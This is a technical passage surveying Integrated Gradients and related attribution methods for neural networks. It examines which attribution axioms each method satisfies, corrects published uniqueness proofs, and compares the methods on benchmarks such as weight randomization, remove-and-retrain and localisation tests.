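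For f(x) = x² at x = 2, the average output is μ² + σ², which rises from 1 at the start of the path to 4.06 at the end. The change in μ contributes 4 and the change in σ contributes −0.94, so the score is 3.06. This equals the rise in the average output, so completeness holds for these average outputs.

Averaging makes the attribution depend less on the model's behavior along any one line. In a test with two features, Murphy and Shrestha moved a bump in the model's output around the baseline, keeping it far from the input. IG's scores changed sharply when the bump crossed the straight path, while Reveal-IG's changed less.

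The individual samples are unrealistic because each pixel receives independent noise. For tabular data, Reveal-IG draws each feature from real records but mixes values from different records, which can create impossible combinations. This version needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for decision trees, which have no useful gradients.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Reveal-IG came first or second on every reported measure for both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The comparison included IG, Guided IG, Blur IG, expected gradients and SmoothGrad. Reveal-IG's lead was largest in tests that use the sign of the scores.

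### Cost and axioms

Of the six methods, only Manifold IG and Manifold-Aligned Guided IG follow an estimate of the data manifold.

| Method | What defines closeness | Main extra cost | What the exact scores sum to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold IG | Images from a decoder | Training a VAE and finding a geodesic for each image | Change in output between the two reconstructions |
| Manifold-Aligned Guided IG | Images from a decoder | A pretrained VAE and sequential steps | F(x) − F(x′) |
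| Geodesic IG | The model's gradients | About 840 seconds per image | F(x) − F(x′), if the endpoints stay fixed |
| FRInGe | Predicted probabilities | Solving a system of equations at each step | F(x) minus the output at the last image reached |
| Spectral IG | The strongest patterns in x − x′ | One SVD | F(x) − F(x′) |
| Reveal-IG | Distributions around the input | 500 samples (50 steps of 10) | Change in average output |

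Manifold IG and Spectral IG, like Blur IG, satisfy linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance because their paths do not depend on the classifier, provided that Manifold IG uses the same VAE throughout. Reveal-IG also satisfies these axioms if its final noise level is fixed in advance. Manifold IG can violate sensitivity when a pixel changes along the path and then returns to its baseline value, although Zaher and colleagues list sensitivity among the axioms it satisfies.

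Neither Manifold IG nor Spectral IG preserves symmetry in general. In the earlier example with the decoder (z, z²), Manifold IG gave x₁ and x₂ unequal scores for the model x₁x₂. For Spectral IG, take a 3 × 3 picture on a black baseline, with a 2 × 2 white block in the top-left corner and one white pixel in the bottom-right corner. The block is the stronger pattern and appears first along the path. If the model multiplies the top-left pixel by the bottom-right one, their scores are 0.03 and 0.97, although both pixels have the same input and baseline values and play the same role in the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove a different property: if rotating the picture by 90° or reflecting it never changes the model's output, the attribution map rotates or reflects with the picture.

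Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, Geodesic IG and FRInGe are adaptive path methods. They keep the dummy axiom and implementation invariance but generally lose linearity, for the same reason as Guided IG. Salek and Enguehard state that Geodesic IG keeps all of IG's axioms, including symmetry. They prove symmetry by assuming that the shortest path treats interchangeable features alike, but for the function x₁x₂ the routes along the edges are just as short as the diagonal.

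## What the axioms prove and which ones each method keeps

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms lead to the straight line and to no other path. If so, every method that bends the path must break an axiom. Their argument has two premises:

1. Path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.
2. Among path methods, only IG preserves symmetry.

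"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" allows one exception, since an average over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also satisfy all the axioms. It objects to the Shapley value mainly because of the computation required. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 features, so following a single order of switching them takes 10,000 model calls.

Both premises are false as stated. Later proofs corrected each one by adding a condition, and the case for IG depends on those conditions.

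### Friedman's theorem on sharing costs

The support for the first premise is a theorem from Eric Friedman's 2004 paper *Paths and Consistency in Additive Cost Sharing*. Suppose several towns build a water system together. F(x) is the total cost when town i demands xᵢ, and a method has to give each town a share of it. Friedman's setting has four restrictions:

- The cost is zero when nobody demands anything.
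- Extra demand never lowers the total cost.
- The cost function has continuous derivatives.
- No town's share is negative.

Under these restrictions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a monotone path method or an average of several such methods. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction between its baseline value and its input value. Implementation invariance holds automatically because a cost function specifies only the output for each input.

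Sundararajan and colleagues treated attribution as the same problem with the baseline at zero. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) pointed out that neural networks do not fit the restrictions. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, ReLUs create corners, and scores must sometimes be negative to add up to a fall in the output.

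The last difference is the one that breaks the premise. In cost sharing, the ban on negative shares rules out paths that turn back. The four axioms contain no such ban. The counterexample uses F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and a path that makes a detour:

1. From (0, 0) to (0, 1), x₂ rises while x₁ is 0. The output stays at 0 and neither feature scores.
2. From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x₁ rises while x₂ is 1. Feature 1 scores 1.
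3. From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x₂ falls while x₁ is 1. Feature 2 scores −1.

The attribution is (1, −1), which sums to the correct total of 0. The path does not depend on the model, so linearity, dummy and implementation invariance hold as well. On a monotone path, x₂ would stay at 0 and both features would score 0, so no average of monotone paths can produce this result.

The premise might hold if path methods could also use paths that turn back. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture a version of this with a limit on the length of the paths.

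Linearity and dummy alone prove a weaker result. For a given input and baseline, the score of feature i can depend only on the model's derivative with respect to feature i. If two models have the same derivative for that feature everywhere, their difference does not depend on the feature. By dummy, the feature scores 0 in the difference, so by linearity its scores in the two models are equal.

### Non-decreasing positivity

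The axiom of non-decreasing positivity fixes this by applying Friedman's ban on negative shares to attribution. No feature may have a negative score if the output never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. The detour above violates this axiom because feature 2 scores −1 even though the output of x₁x₂ stays at 0 along every monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for smooth models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. For ReLU networks, the attribution equals the same average wherever the attribution exists, as long as the paths do not run along the network's corners, where its gradient is undefined.

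Friedman's theorem applies to functions that never decrease as an input increases, so the proof extends it to other models by adding a linear function. For example, x₁x₂ − 2x₂ decreases as x₂ increases between (0, 0) and (1, 1), but adding 2x₂ gives x₁x₂, which never decreases there, so the theorem applies. The dummy and completeness axioms require the scores for 2x₂ to be (0, 2). By linearity, subtracting these from the scores for x₁x₂ gives the scores for the original function.

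Xu and colleagues make the same mistake in the Blur IG paper, which claims that path methods are the only ones that satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance (changing a feature's units does not change the scores). Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with another path that turns back. It goes once around the unit square and then along the diagonal to (1, 1). For x₁x₂², it gives scores of (−2/3, 5/3), although the function never falls as either feature rises. They also found a related error in a third uniqueness claim, published by Sundararajan and Najmi in 2020.

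Adding non-decreasing positivity also repairs the claim in the Blur IG paper, but Blur IG does not satisfy the new axiom, so the repaired theorem excludes the method it was meant to justify. In the earlier example of two dark pixels, Blur IG gave one of them a score of about −0.019 for the model x₁x₂. Both pixels were black at each end of the path, so a monotone path would have kept them black and the output at 0.

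### Completeness fixes only the sum

Completeness guarantees sensitivity(a) on monotone paths, but Sundararajan and colleagues stated this as a general rule, and Sarpong and Commey repeat it.

On other paths, a feature can score 0 even if it is the only one that changed and the output changed too. In the x₁x₂ example with baseline (0, 1) and input (1, 1), only feature 1 changes, and the output rises from 0 to 1. A path from the baseline to the input can run through (0, 0) and then (1, 0). On this path, x₂ falls while x₁ is 0, then x₁ rises while x₂ is 0, and neither step changes the output. The output rises only in the last step, when x₂ returns to 1, so feature 2 is credited with the entire change. The scores are (0, 1), which satisfy completeness even though feature 1 scores 0.

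A path that loops can push the scores arbitrarily far apart while their sum stays correct. Lundstrom and colleagues consider x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along a path that first travels n times clockwise around the unit square. Each lap adds 1 to feature 1's score and subtracts 1 from feature 2's, so the scores are (0.5 + n, 0.5 − n), which sum to 1 for every n.

That path breaks symmetry, but a small change fixes this. For a model with two features, the path circles the rectangle between baseline and input only if the features differ in their baseline or input values. Otherwise, it goes straight. At the input (1, 0.5), a thousand laps give x₁x₂ the scores (500.25, −499.75). This method satisfies all six original axioms. Symmetry applies only when the features have equal baseline values and equal input values, and then the path is straight. If only one feature changes, the rectangle collapses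 to a line and the laps cancel. The six axioms are therefore too weak to rule out plainly absurd scores. The seventh, non-decreasing positivity, was added later but is important because it excludes this method.

Reasonable methods can satisfy completeness and still divide the change in output differently among the features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, whose output rises by 2¹⁰¹ from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (2, 2). The Shapley value gives each feature half of the rise, as it did for x₁x₂². IG gives feature 1 a share of 100/101, in proportion to the number of times it appears in the product. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find IG's division more equitable, and for this function it is hard to disagree, but completeness does not favor either one.

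It is also easy to force any scores to have the right sum. For 3x₁ + 0.5x₂² at (1, 1), SmoothGrad gives (3, 1), while the output rises by 3.5 from a baseline of (0, 0). Multiplying both scores by 0.875 makes them complete and gives (2.625, 0.875), but the model's two terms contribute 3 and 0.5, so the first score is now worse. The correction also breaks linearity, because the multiplier depends on the model.

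Completeness needs a slightly stronger condition than the original paper's, which required the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the counterexample of Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its derivative is 0 almost everywhere. IG would give its only feature a score of 0. Common networks avoid this problem because there is a limit to how fast their output can change. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for models that have such a limit and are differentiable at almost every point of the path.

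The second condition can fail even for a simple model. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no derivative with respect to either feature anywhere on the diagonal, which is the path IG takes from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software still returns scores. If it treats the slope at a ReLU's corner as zero, coding the function as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives (0, 1), and coding it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives (1, 0). Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, but they differ for two networks that compute the same function, so IG violates implementation invariance in practice here.

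### A curved path that preserves symmetry

The second premise, that only the straight line preserves symmetry, fails for a different reason. The symmetry axiom constrains the path only when two features share the same baseline value and the same input value.

Lerma and Lucas use this gap to construct a counterexample. They add a bend to the straight line, of a size that depends on how far apart the two features' values are. If the values are equal in both baseline and input, the bend vanishes and the path is IG's. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simpler path for values between 0 and 1:

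γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Two features with the same start and end have the same exponent, so they move together and, if they are interchangeable, get equal scores. Features that change by different amounts move on different schedules. For the function x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), the exponents are 1 and 0.25, so x₂ makes most of its change early. The scores are (0.4, 0.1), whereas IG gives (0.25, 0.25).

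The simpler path also avoids an error in the earlier example. Lerma and Lucas state that their path is monotone, but it isn't for all endpoints. From (0, 0) to (1, 3), its first coordinate is 4t² − 3t, which falls to about −0.56 before rising to 1. The counterexample to the second premise is still valid because the path is monotone for other endpoints, such as (0, 0) and (1, 0.5).

Lerma and Lucas also prove the result that the original argument does establish. If two features have the same start and end values on a strictly monotone path, symmetry holds for every model only if the two features stay equal along the whole path. For a pure black-and-white drawing with a black baseline, the path must therefore be a straight line, because all the white pixels must brighten together and the black ones cannot change. In a photograph, pixels of the same shade must change together, but different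 shades can change at different rates.

Lerma and Lucas call their path artificial and see no reason to use it instead of IG, but it is evidence that the symmetry axiom alone does not single out the straight line. Salek and Enguehard still cite the original claim in 2025, along with the Guided IG paper's qualification that other paths may be symmetric for one specific function. That qualification explains how Guided IG can preserve symmetry. Its path changes with the model, while the original claim concerns one fixed path that has to work for every model.

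### What does single out integrated gradients

A sound version of the second premise adds affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only method that does all of the following:

- It uses a single monotone path.
- It preserves symmetry.
- It gives the same scores when a feature changes units.

The idea of the proof is to shift and rescale each feature that changes, so that the baseline becomes (0, 0, …, 0) and the input becomes (1, 1, …, 1). The features then all equal one another at each end of the path, so symmetry applies to every pair and forces the path onto the diagonal. Changing back to the original units turns the diagonal into the straight line from x′ to x.

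The curved path above fails the condition on units. Recording x₂ in units half the size changes the input from (1, 0.5) to (1, 1) and the scores from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25).

This characterisation assumes a single path but not which one, and others in the same paper assume no path at all, so Sarpong and Commey are wrong to caution that every such characterisation fixes the path in advance. One of those that assume no path uses proportionality. This axiom requires that when a model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, each feature scores in proportion to its value, just as investors in one fund would expect to be paid in proportion to their stakes. Only IG satisfies proportionality together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.

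The result is a reason to use IG only if one wants the added condition. Invariance to units is easy to accept for temperatures in a patient's record, but proportionality is less obviously right. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that at first glance it suits cost sharing better than machine learning. They also doubt that there is a single best attribution method, since no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

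### The axioms method by method

The table shows which axioms each method keeps when its scores are exact, without errors from sampling, step size or rounding. It covers the versions of SmoothGrad and VarGrad that use the plain gradient, and GradientSHAP without its optional noise.

| Method | Completeness: scores sum to | Sensitivity(a) | Dummy | Linearity | Implementation invariance | Symmetry |
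|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | F(x) − F(x′) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | No guaranteed total | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VarGrad | No guaranteed total | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GradientSHAP | F(x) − mean output over the baselines | In its random-baseline form | Yes | Yes | Yes | If swapping the features leaves the baseline distribution unchanged |
| Blur IG | F(x) − output at the most blurred image | Does not arise, except at the picture's edges | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
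| Guided IG | F(x) − F(x′), for smooth models | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

SmoothGrad and VarGrad preserve symmetry because the noise has the same distribution for every feature. If two interchangeable features have equal values, swapping them in a noisy copy produces another copy that is equally likely, so their derivatives have the same mean and variance. A finite sample will still give the two features slightly different scores.

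Sarpong and Commey's similar matrix differs from this table in several cells. It lists Guided IG as satisfying linearity, but adding a small multiple of x₁ to x₁x₂ breaks linearity. It lists SmoothGrad and Guided IG as failing symmetry. It also lists expected gradients as satisfying symmetry without the condition on the baselines, which uneven baselines such as (0, 0) and (1, 0) violate.

### Does losing an axiom matter in practice?

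An axiom guarantees a property for every model and every input, whereas an experiment can only check the ones it tests. For example, all the methods in the table satisfy the dummy axiom, so a lender who finds a non-zero score for postcode knows that the model uses postcode. A method that doesn't satisfy it, such as the entropy-regularized IG described earlier, can give a non-zero score to a column the model ignores.

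Completeness matters most when the model's output is used as a number. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums. A customer who asks why they pay 200 more than the reference customer needs amounts that add up to 200, which SmoothGrad does not guarantee. Completeness also provides a simple check that SmoothGrad and VarGrad lack, since a gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output reveals an error in the calculation.

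Guided IG's loss of linearity is more worrying. In the earlier example, adding a tiny term in x₁ removed all of feature 2's credit, although the model used feature 2 exactly as before. This cannot happen with a method that satisfies both linearity and dummy. A hospital that averages the predictions of five networks could also explain the combined prediction by averaging their five IG maps, but it cannot do this with Guided IG maps.

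One argument against giving the axioms much weight is that some of them rarely apply to photographs. Sensitivity(a) concerns inputs that differ from the baseline in a single feature, and a photograph differs from a black image in many thousands. Symmetry seldom applies either, because so few pairs of pixels are interchangeable. Blur IG does fail symmetry, but this may never change the answer for a user who only wants to know which part of a photograph mattered.

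Keeping every axiom also doesn't guarantee stable scores. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG changes gradually with the input when the model's gradient does, but may not when the model contains ReLUs or maxima. For max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives (0, 1.001) at the input (1, 1.001) and (1.001, 0) at (1.001, 1). Guided IG has the same kind of jump as a drawback, but IG has it despite keeping the most axioms of any method in the table.

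Completeness can even be undesirable when someone wants to know how a slight change in a feature would affect the output. Suppose one model is f(x) = x and another is g(x) = 4x − 3x². Both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so with a baseline of 0, every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 at x = 1 in both models. But a small increase from x = 1 raises f and lowers g. The gradient captures this difference, since it is 1 for f and −2 for g.

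Some designers now give up an axiom on purpose. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) presents a path method that follows assumed causal links between features. It proves completeness, linearity, symmetry, implementation invariance and sensitivity(a), some of them under extra conditions on the causal graph, and explains why the method fails one axiom. Dummy is the natural axiom for a causal method to give up. If smoking affects a risk score only through a lung measurement, and the model reads the measurement but not the smoking column, dummy requires smoking to get an attribution of 0, while a doctor looking for causes would want it to get more.

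An axiom is worth insisting on when someone will rely on exactly what it guarantees, as the insurer relies on the sum and the lender relies on the dummy axiom. The table is a poor guide for ranking the methods in general. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad at every noise level have identical rows, yet they can rank the two features of 0.1 sin(50x₁) + 0.1 sin(20x₂) in opposite orders. The axioms in the table don't help to choose between them, or to choose a baseline, a maximum blur or a number of anchors.

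## Tests that compare the methods

When the axioms aren't enough to choose between methods, researchers compare them by experiment. The correct attributions aren't known, so each test measures something related, such as whether the attribution map changes when the network's weights do, or how well it overlaps with the object. The results depend heavily on the test. SmoothGrad did worse than random scores in a well-known test that deletes pixels, but it was among the best methods in a test of overlap with objects.

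### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test, which they ran on Inception v3 and on smaller networks:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights nearest the output with random values and compute the map again.
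3. Continue towards the input, one block of layers at a time, until the whole network is random. Inception v3 takes 17 such steps.
4. Compare each new map with the original, using rank correlations and measures of image similarity.

In a second version, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

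The gradient's maps changed substantially in both versions of the test, and SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. Guided backpropagation did badly. Its maps for a trained Inception v4 and one with random weights were virtually indistinguishable on an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age. Adebayo and colleagues also plotted results for VarGrad but drew no conclusion about it.

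For IG, the result depends on whether the scores keep their signs. The correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when the scores were signed, but stayed high when absolute values were used. In the absolute-value maps, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized.

The cause is the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the IG formula. Suppose the baseline is black, two pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.1, and their average gradients are independent random draws from the same normal distribution. The brighter pixel then has the larger absolute score 93% of the time, although the gradients contain no information. The map therefore resembles the photograph whatever the model's weights are, and only the signs are random. A map of absolute IG scores may show mostly the photograph.

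Passing this test is only weak evidence for a method. A program that seeded a random number generator with the weights and returned the resulting noise as a map would pass perfectly. Noisy methods likewise have an advantage, because two unrelated noise patterns have a correlation near zero.

A method can also fail the test without being faulty. Adebayo and colleagues analysed an untrained network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the ReLUs around it are on. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map shows edges even though the network has learned nothing. Some similarity between the maps of trained and random networks may therefore correctly reflect the architecture. Randomising the layers nearest the input last adds to the similarity, because those layers keep their trained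 weights until the end.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) ran a similar test on newer networks, including vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention layers. The test randomised ten randomly chosen layers and measured the change in the map as 1 minus the absolute correlation with the original, so a value of 1 means that no correlation remained.

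| Network | Gradient | IG | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.773 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.888 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.930 |
| ViT-L/16, a larger vision transformer | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.922 |

IG's maps changed least of the three methods' in seven of the eight networks tested, which fits the explanation that part of an IG map comes from the image. GradientSHAP also multiplies by the difference from the baseline, but its maps changed more than IG's. Some of this extra change may be sampling error, because two GradientSHAP runs with different random draws would differ even on an unchanged network. The figures come from only 32 pet photographs for each of three training runs.

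### Deleting pixels and retraining

Deleting the pixels that a method ranks highest should make a network less accurate, but any deletion also lowers accuracy by making the images unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

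Their benchmark, remove and retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and take the average.

A larger fall in accuracy counts as a better result. Testing one method on one dataset takes 25 training runs.

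Hooker and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

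They then used ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). Two controls did not use the network: a random ranking, and a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how sharply the brightness changes around them. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks when only 10% of the pixels remained. The "lowest 10%" columns show accuracy after every pixel that a method ranked higher was deleted, so a good method should have a low number. The "highest 10%" columns come from a reversed test that keeps the top-ranked pixels, so a good method should have a high number. With all pixels in place, accuracy was 84.54% on Food 101 and 66.65% on Birdsnap.

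| Ranking | Food 101, lowest 10% kept | Food 101, highest 10% kept | Birdsnap, lowest 10% kept | Birdsnap, highest 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.37 | 68.13 | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Sobel filter | 69.58 | 69.08 | 44.33 | 44.81 |
| Gradient | 78.36 | 78.82 | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| IG | 80.87 | 82.35 | 60.30 | 62.64 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 83.30 | 65.02 | 64.64 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 8.34 | 73.05 | 12.40 | 55.32 |
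| VarGrad | 15.69 | 74.24 | 9.23 | 55.03 |

In the deletion test, the gradient, IG and SmoothGrad all did worse than a random ranking. Removing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered the network's accuracy on Food 101 by only 1.4 percentage points. VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad did far better than random, even though VarGrad ignores features with a constant gradient. Hooker and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet.

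The reversed test gives a different order, with SmoothGrad first on both datasets. Hooker and colleagues judged this test poor at separating the methods, but its results help explain the deletion test. For SmoothGrad, the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels were as useful as the highest-ranked 10%. A ranking that keeps the signs of the scores should produce this result, because the pixels at the bottom have strongly negative scores and affect the output as much as those at the top, while the pixels with little effect are in the middle.

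Squaring a score before ranking removes its sign. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores from the gradient, IG and guided backpropagation, all three methods became slightly better than random. The sign therefore explains why such methods did worse than random, but not why VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad did so much better. SmoothGrad was ranked by signed scores, so its result may not apply to the maps people usually look at, which show absolute values.

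A more basic weakness of ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one being explained. For the network that detects pneumonia from a hospital label, a faithful map ranks the label first. Once ROAR removes the label, the retrained network can learn to use the lungs instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall and the faithful map would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of redundant information is gone, which is partly why they delete pixels at several levels.

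### Blurring a map improves its result

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026), which first appeared in 2023, questions whether a good ROAR result shows that an attribution map contains any information about the network. The argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring a map without using the network therefore cannot add information about the network, so a test of how well maps describe the network should not systematically give higher scores to the blurred versions.

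Less detailed maps usually scored better on ROAR. Song and colleagues tested seven attribution methods and two controls on three image datasets, deleting 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Blurring the maps improved the result in 76 of the 81 comparisons. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby, which also removes detail, improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant of ROAR, changes how pixels are deleted so that the shape of the gap reveals less about the object. It had the same problem, as blurring improved the result in 78 comparisons and using the largest nearby value improved it in 76.

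They also construct a small example in which a map with no information about the network gets a perfect result. An image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and its label is the colour of pixel 1. Depending on the network, an attribution method ranks pixel 1 first half the time and pixel 2 first the other half. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixel, so the label remains readable in half the cases. If a fixed map that always ranks pixel 1 first replaces every map, ROAR always deletes the pixel that determines the label, and a retrained network can only guess. The fixed map gets a better result, even though it is the same for every network and so reveals nothing about any of them.

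The likely reason for the preference is the shape of the deleted area. If the missing pixels are scattered, a network can fill in each one from its neighbours. A solid gap is much harder to fill. On CUB-200, another dataset of birds, Song and colleagues deleted either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area:

| Area deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
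|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

The rectangle uses no information about the network or even the image, yet by ROAR's standard it is an excellent attribution method.

Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad tended to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted pixels spread over the image. The random control in their table also deletes scattered pixels, so it is too easy to beat for any method whose maps have solid patches, which casts doubt on the size of VarGrad's lead.

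A rough comparison with the rectangles suggests that the shape of the deleted region does not fully explain VarGrad's lead. With 10% of the pixels deleted, VarGrad lowered accuracy on Birdsnap to 41.71%, which is 18 points below the random control. Deleting a random rectangle of that size on CUB-200 left accuracy only 10 points below deleting scattered pixels. With 50% deleted, the rectangle had the larger gap, at 43 points compared with 18 for VarGrad. The datasets and training differ, so the comparison is only indicative, but VarGrad's results are most convincing when it deletes few pixels.

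Song and colleagues also measured how much neighbouring values differ within each map. This measure accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted. Smoothness could still be a sign of quality, since a map that highlights a whole solid object will be smooth. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps with ROAR results, but they don't advise against using ROAR. Their experiments cover only images and leave open whether a similar bias affects text, where deleting a word is not directly equivalent to leaving a gap in a picture.

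### Agreement with human annotations

Localisation tests compare a map with the region a person marked as the object. The usual measure is the AUC from the retina test, where random scores get 0.5. These tests need no retraining, and many papers report them.

In the Blur IG paper, Xu and colleagues reported an ImageNet AUC of 0.738 for Blur IG and 0.729 for the best variant of IG. XRAI, which divides the image into segments and sums the IG scores within each, scored much higher, at 0.836. Kapishnikov and colleagues later compared more methods, using a black baseline wherever a method needed one. Their AUC for Blur IG was lower than in the original paper, so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable.

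| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, which ignores the model | 0.610 | 0.606 |
| Gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 |
| SmoothGrad applied to IG | 0.773 | 0.662 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.795 | 0.685 |
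| XRAI applied to IG | 0.765 | 0.631 |
| XRAI applied to Guided IG, no anchors | 0.829 | 0.718 |

Averaging over noise improved IG more than either of the new paths did. Combining noise averaging with Guided IG worked even better, but without anchors the combination scored only slightly higher than SmoothGrad with IG (0.776 versus 0.773). Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad and Guided IG remove much of the same noise.

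Some of these differences are smaller than the effect of changing IG's baseline. On ImageNet, IG's AUC is 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with scores averaged over a black and a white baseline, and 0.689 with two random baselines. Blur IG's AUC is 0.662, so whether it does better than IG on this test depends on IG's baseline.

The type of image can matter even more. On the retina photographs discussed earlier, SmoothGrad lowered IG's AUC from 0.833 to 0.637. Signs of diabetic eye disease can be tiny, and Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser maps may suit these images better. Averaging over noise, which helps with large solid objects, can erase the evidence when the target is a few small spots.

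### Why a good outline is not a faithful explanation

A localisation test measures whether a map marks the object, not whether the network used it. Suppose a classifier recognises boats mainly by the water around them. A faithful map highlights the water and gets an AUC below 0.5, while a program that outlines boats without running the classifier gets an AUC close to 1.

Smooth maps also have an advantage here, as they do in ROAR. Suppose pixels on the object score higher on average than other pixels, by half the standard deviation of the random variation in both groups. The AUC is then 0.64. If the variation is independent from pixel to pixel, replacing each score with the average of nine neighbouring scores reduces the standard deviation to a third. This raises the AUC to about 0.86, although the map contains no new information about the network. XRAI's segments similarly improve the outline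 without adding information about how the network made its prediction, because they come from the image alone.

This helps explain why SmoothGrad's results in ROAR and in localisation are so different. Noise averaging produces coherent bright areas on the object, which score well in localisation tests. ROAR ranked SmoothGrad's scores by their signed values, which left the most negative pixels in place. Neither result settles how faithful SmoothGrad is. The plain gradient did better than IG in ROAR's deletion test on both datasets in the table, but IG had the higher AUC in localisation.

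### Softmax information curves

The softmax information curve tests a method using the network's output instead of human annotations. The test starts with only the parts of an image that the method scores highest, then reveals more, recording the probability the network gives to the class. The probability rises as more of the image is revealed, and the area under the curve of these probabilities is the method's result. A method does well if the network can recognise the object from a small part of the image.

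The table shows Kapishnikov and colleagues' results with the average of a black and a white baseline. The last column gives the localisation AUC with the same baselines, so the two tests can be compared on the same network.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception: information curve | Open Images, ResNet: information curve | Open Images, ResNet: localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.371 | 0.537 | 0.606 |
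| Gradient | 0.431 | 0.595 | 0.505 |
| IG | 0.499 | 0.694 | 0.572 |
| Blur IG | 0.501 | 0.659 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.516 | 0.634 | 0.625 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.546 | 0.701 | 0.639 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.551 | 0.734 | 0.634 |
| XRAI applied to IG | 0.736 | 0.843 | 0.697 |

On Open Images, the two tests rank IG, Blur IG and Guided IG without anchors in opposite orders. The disagreement is clearest for the edge detector, which matches the annotated regions better than IG does, although the network recognises the class much sooner from the pixels that IG selects. Some of those pixels presumably lie outside the annotated region but still help the network. The information curve is the more relevant test for a user who wants to know what the network relies on.

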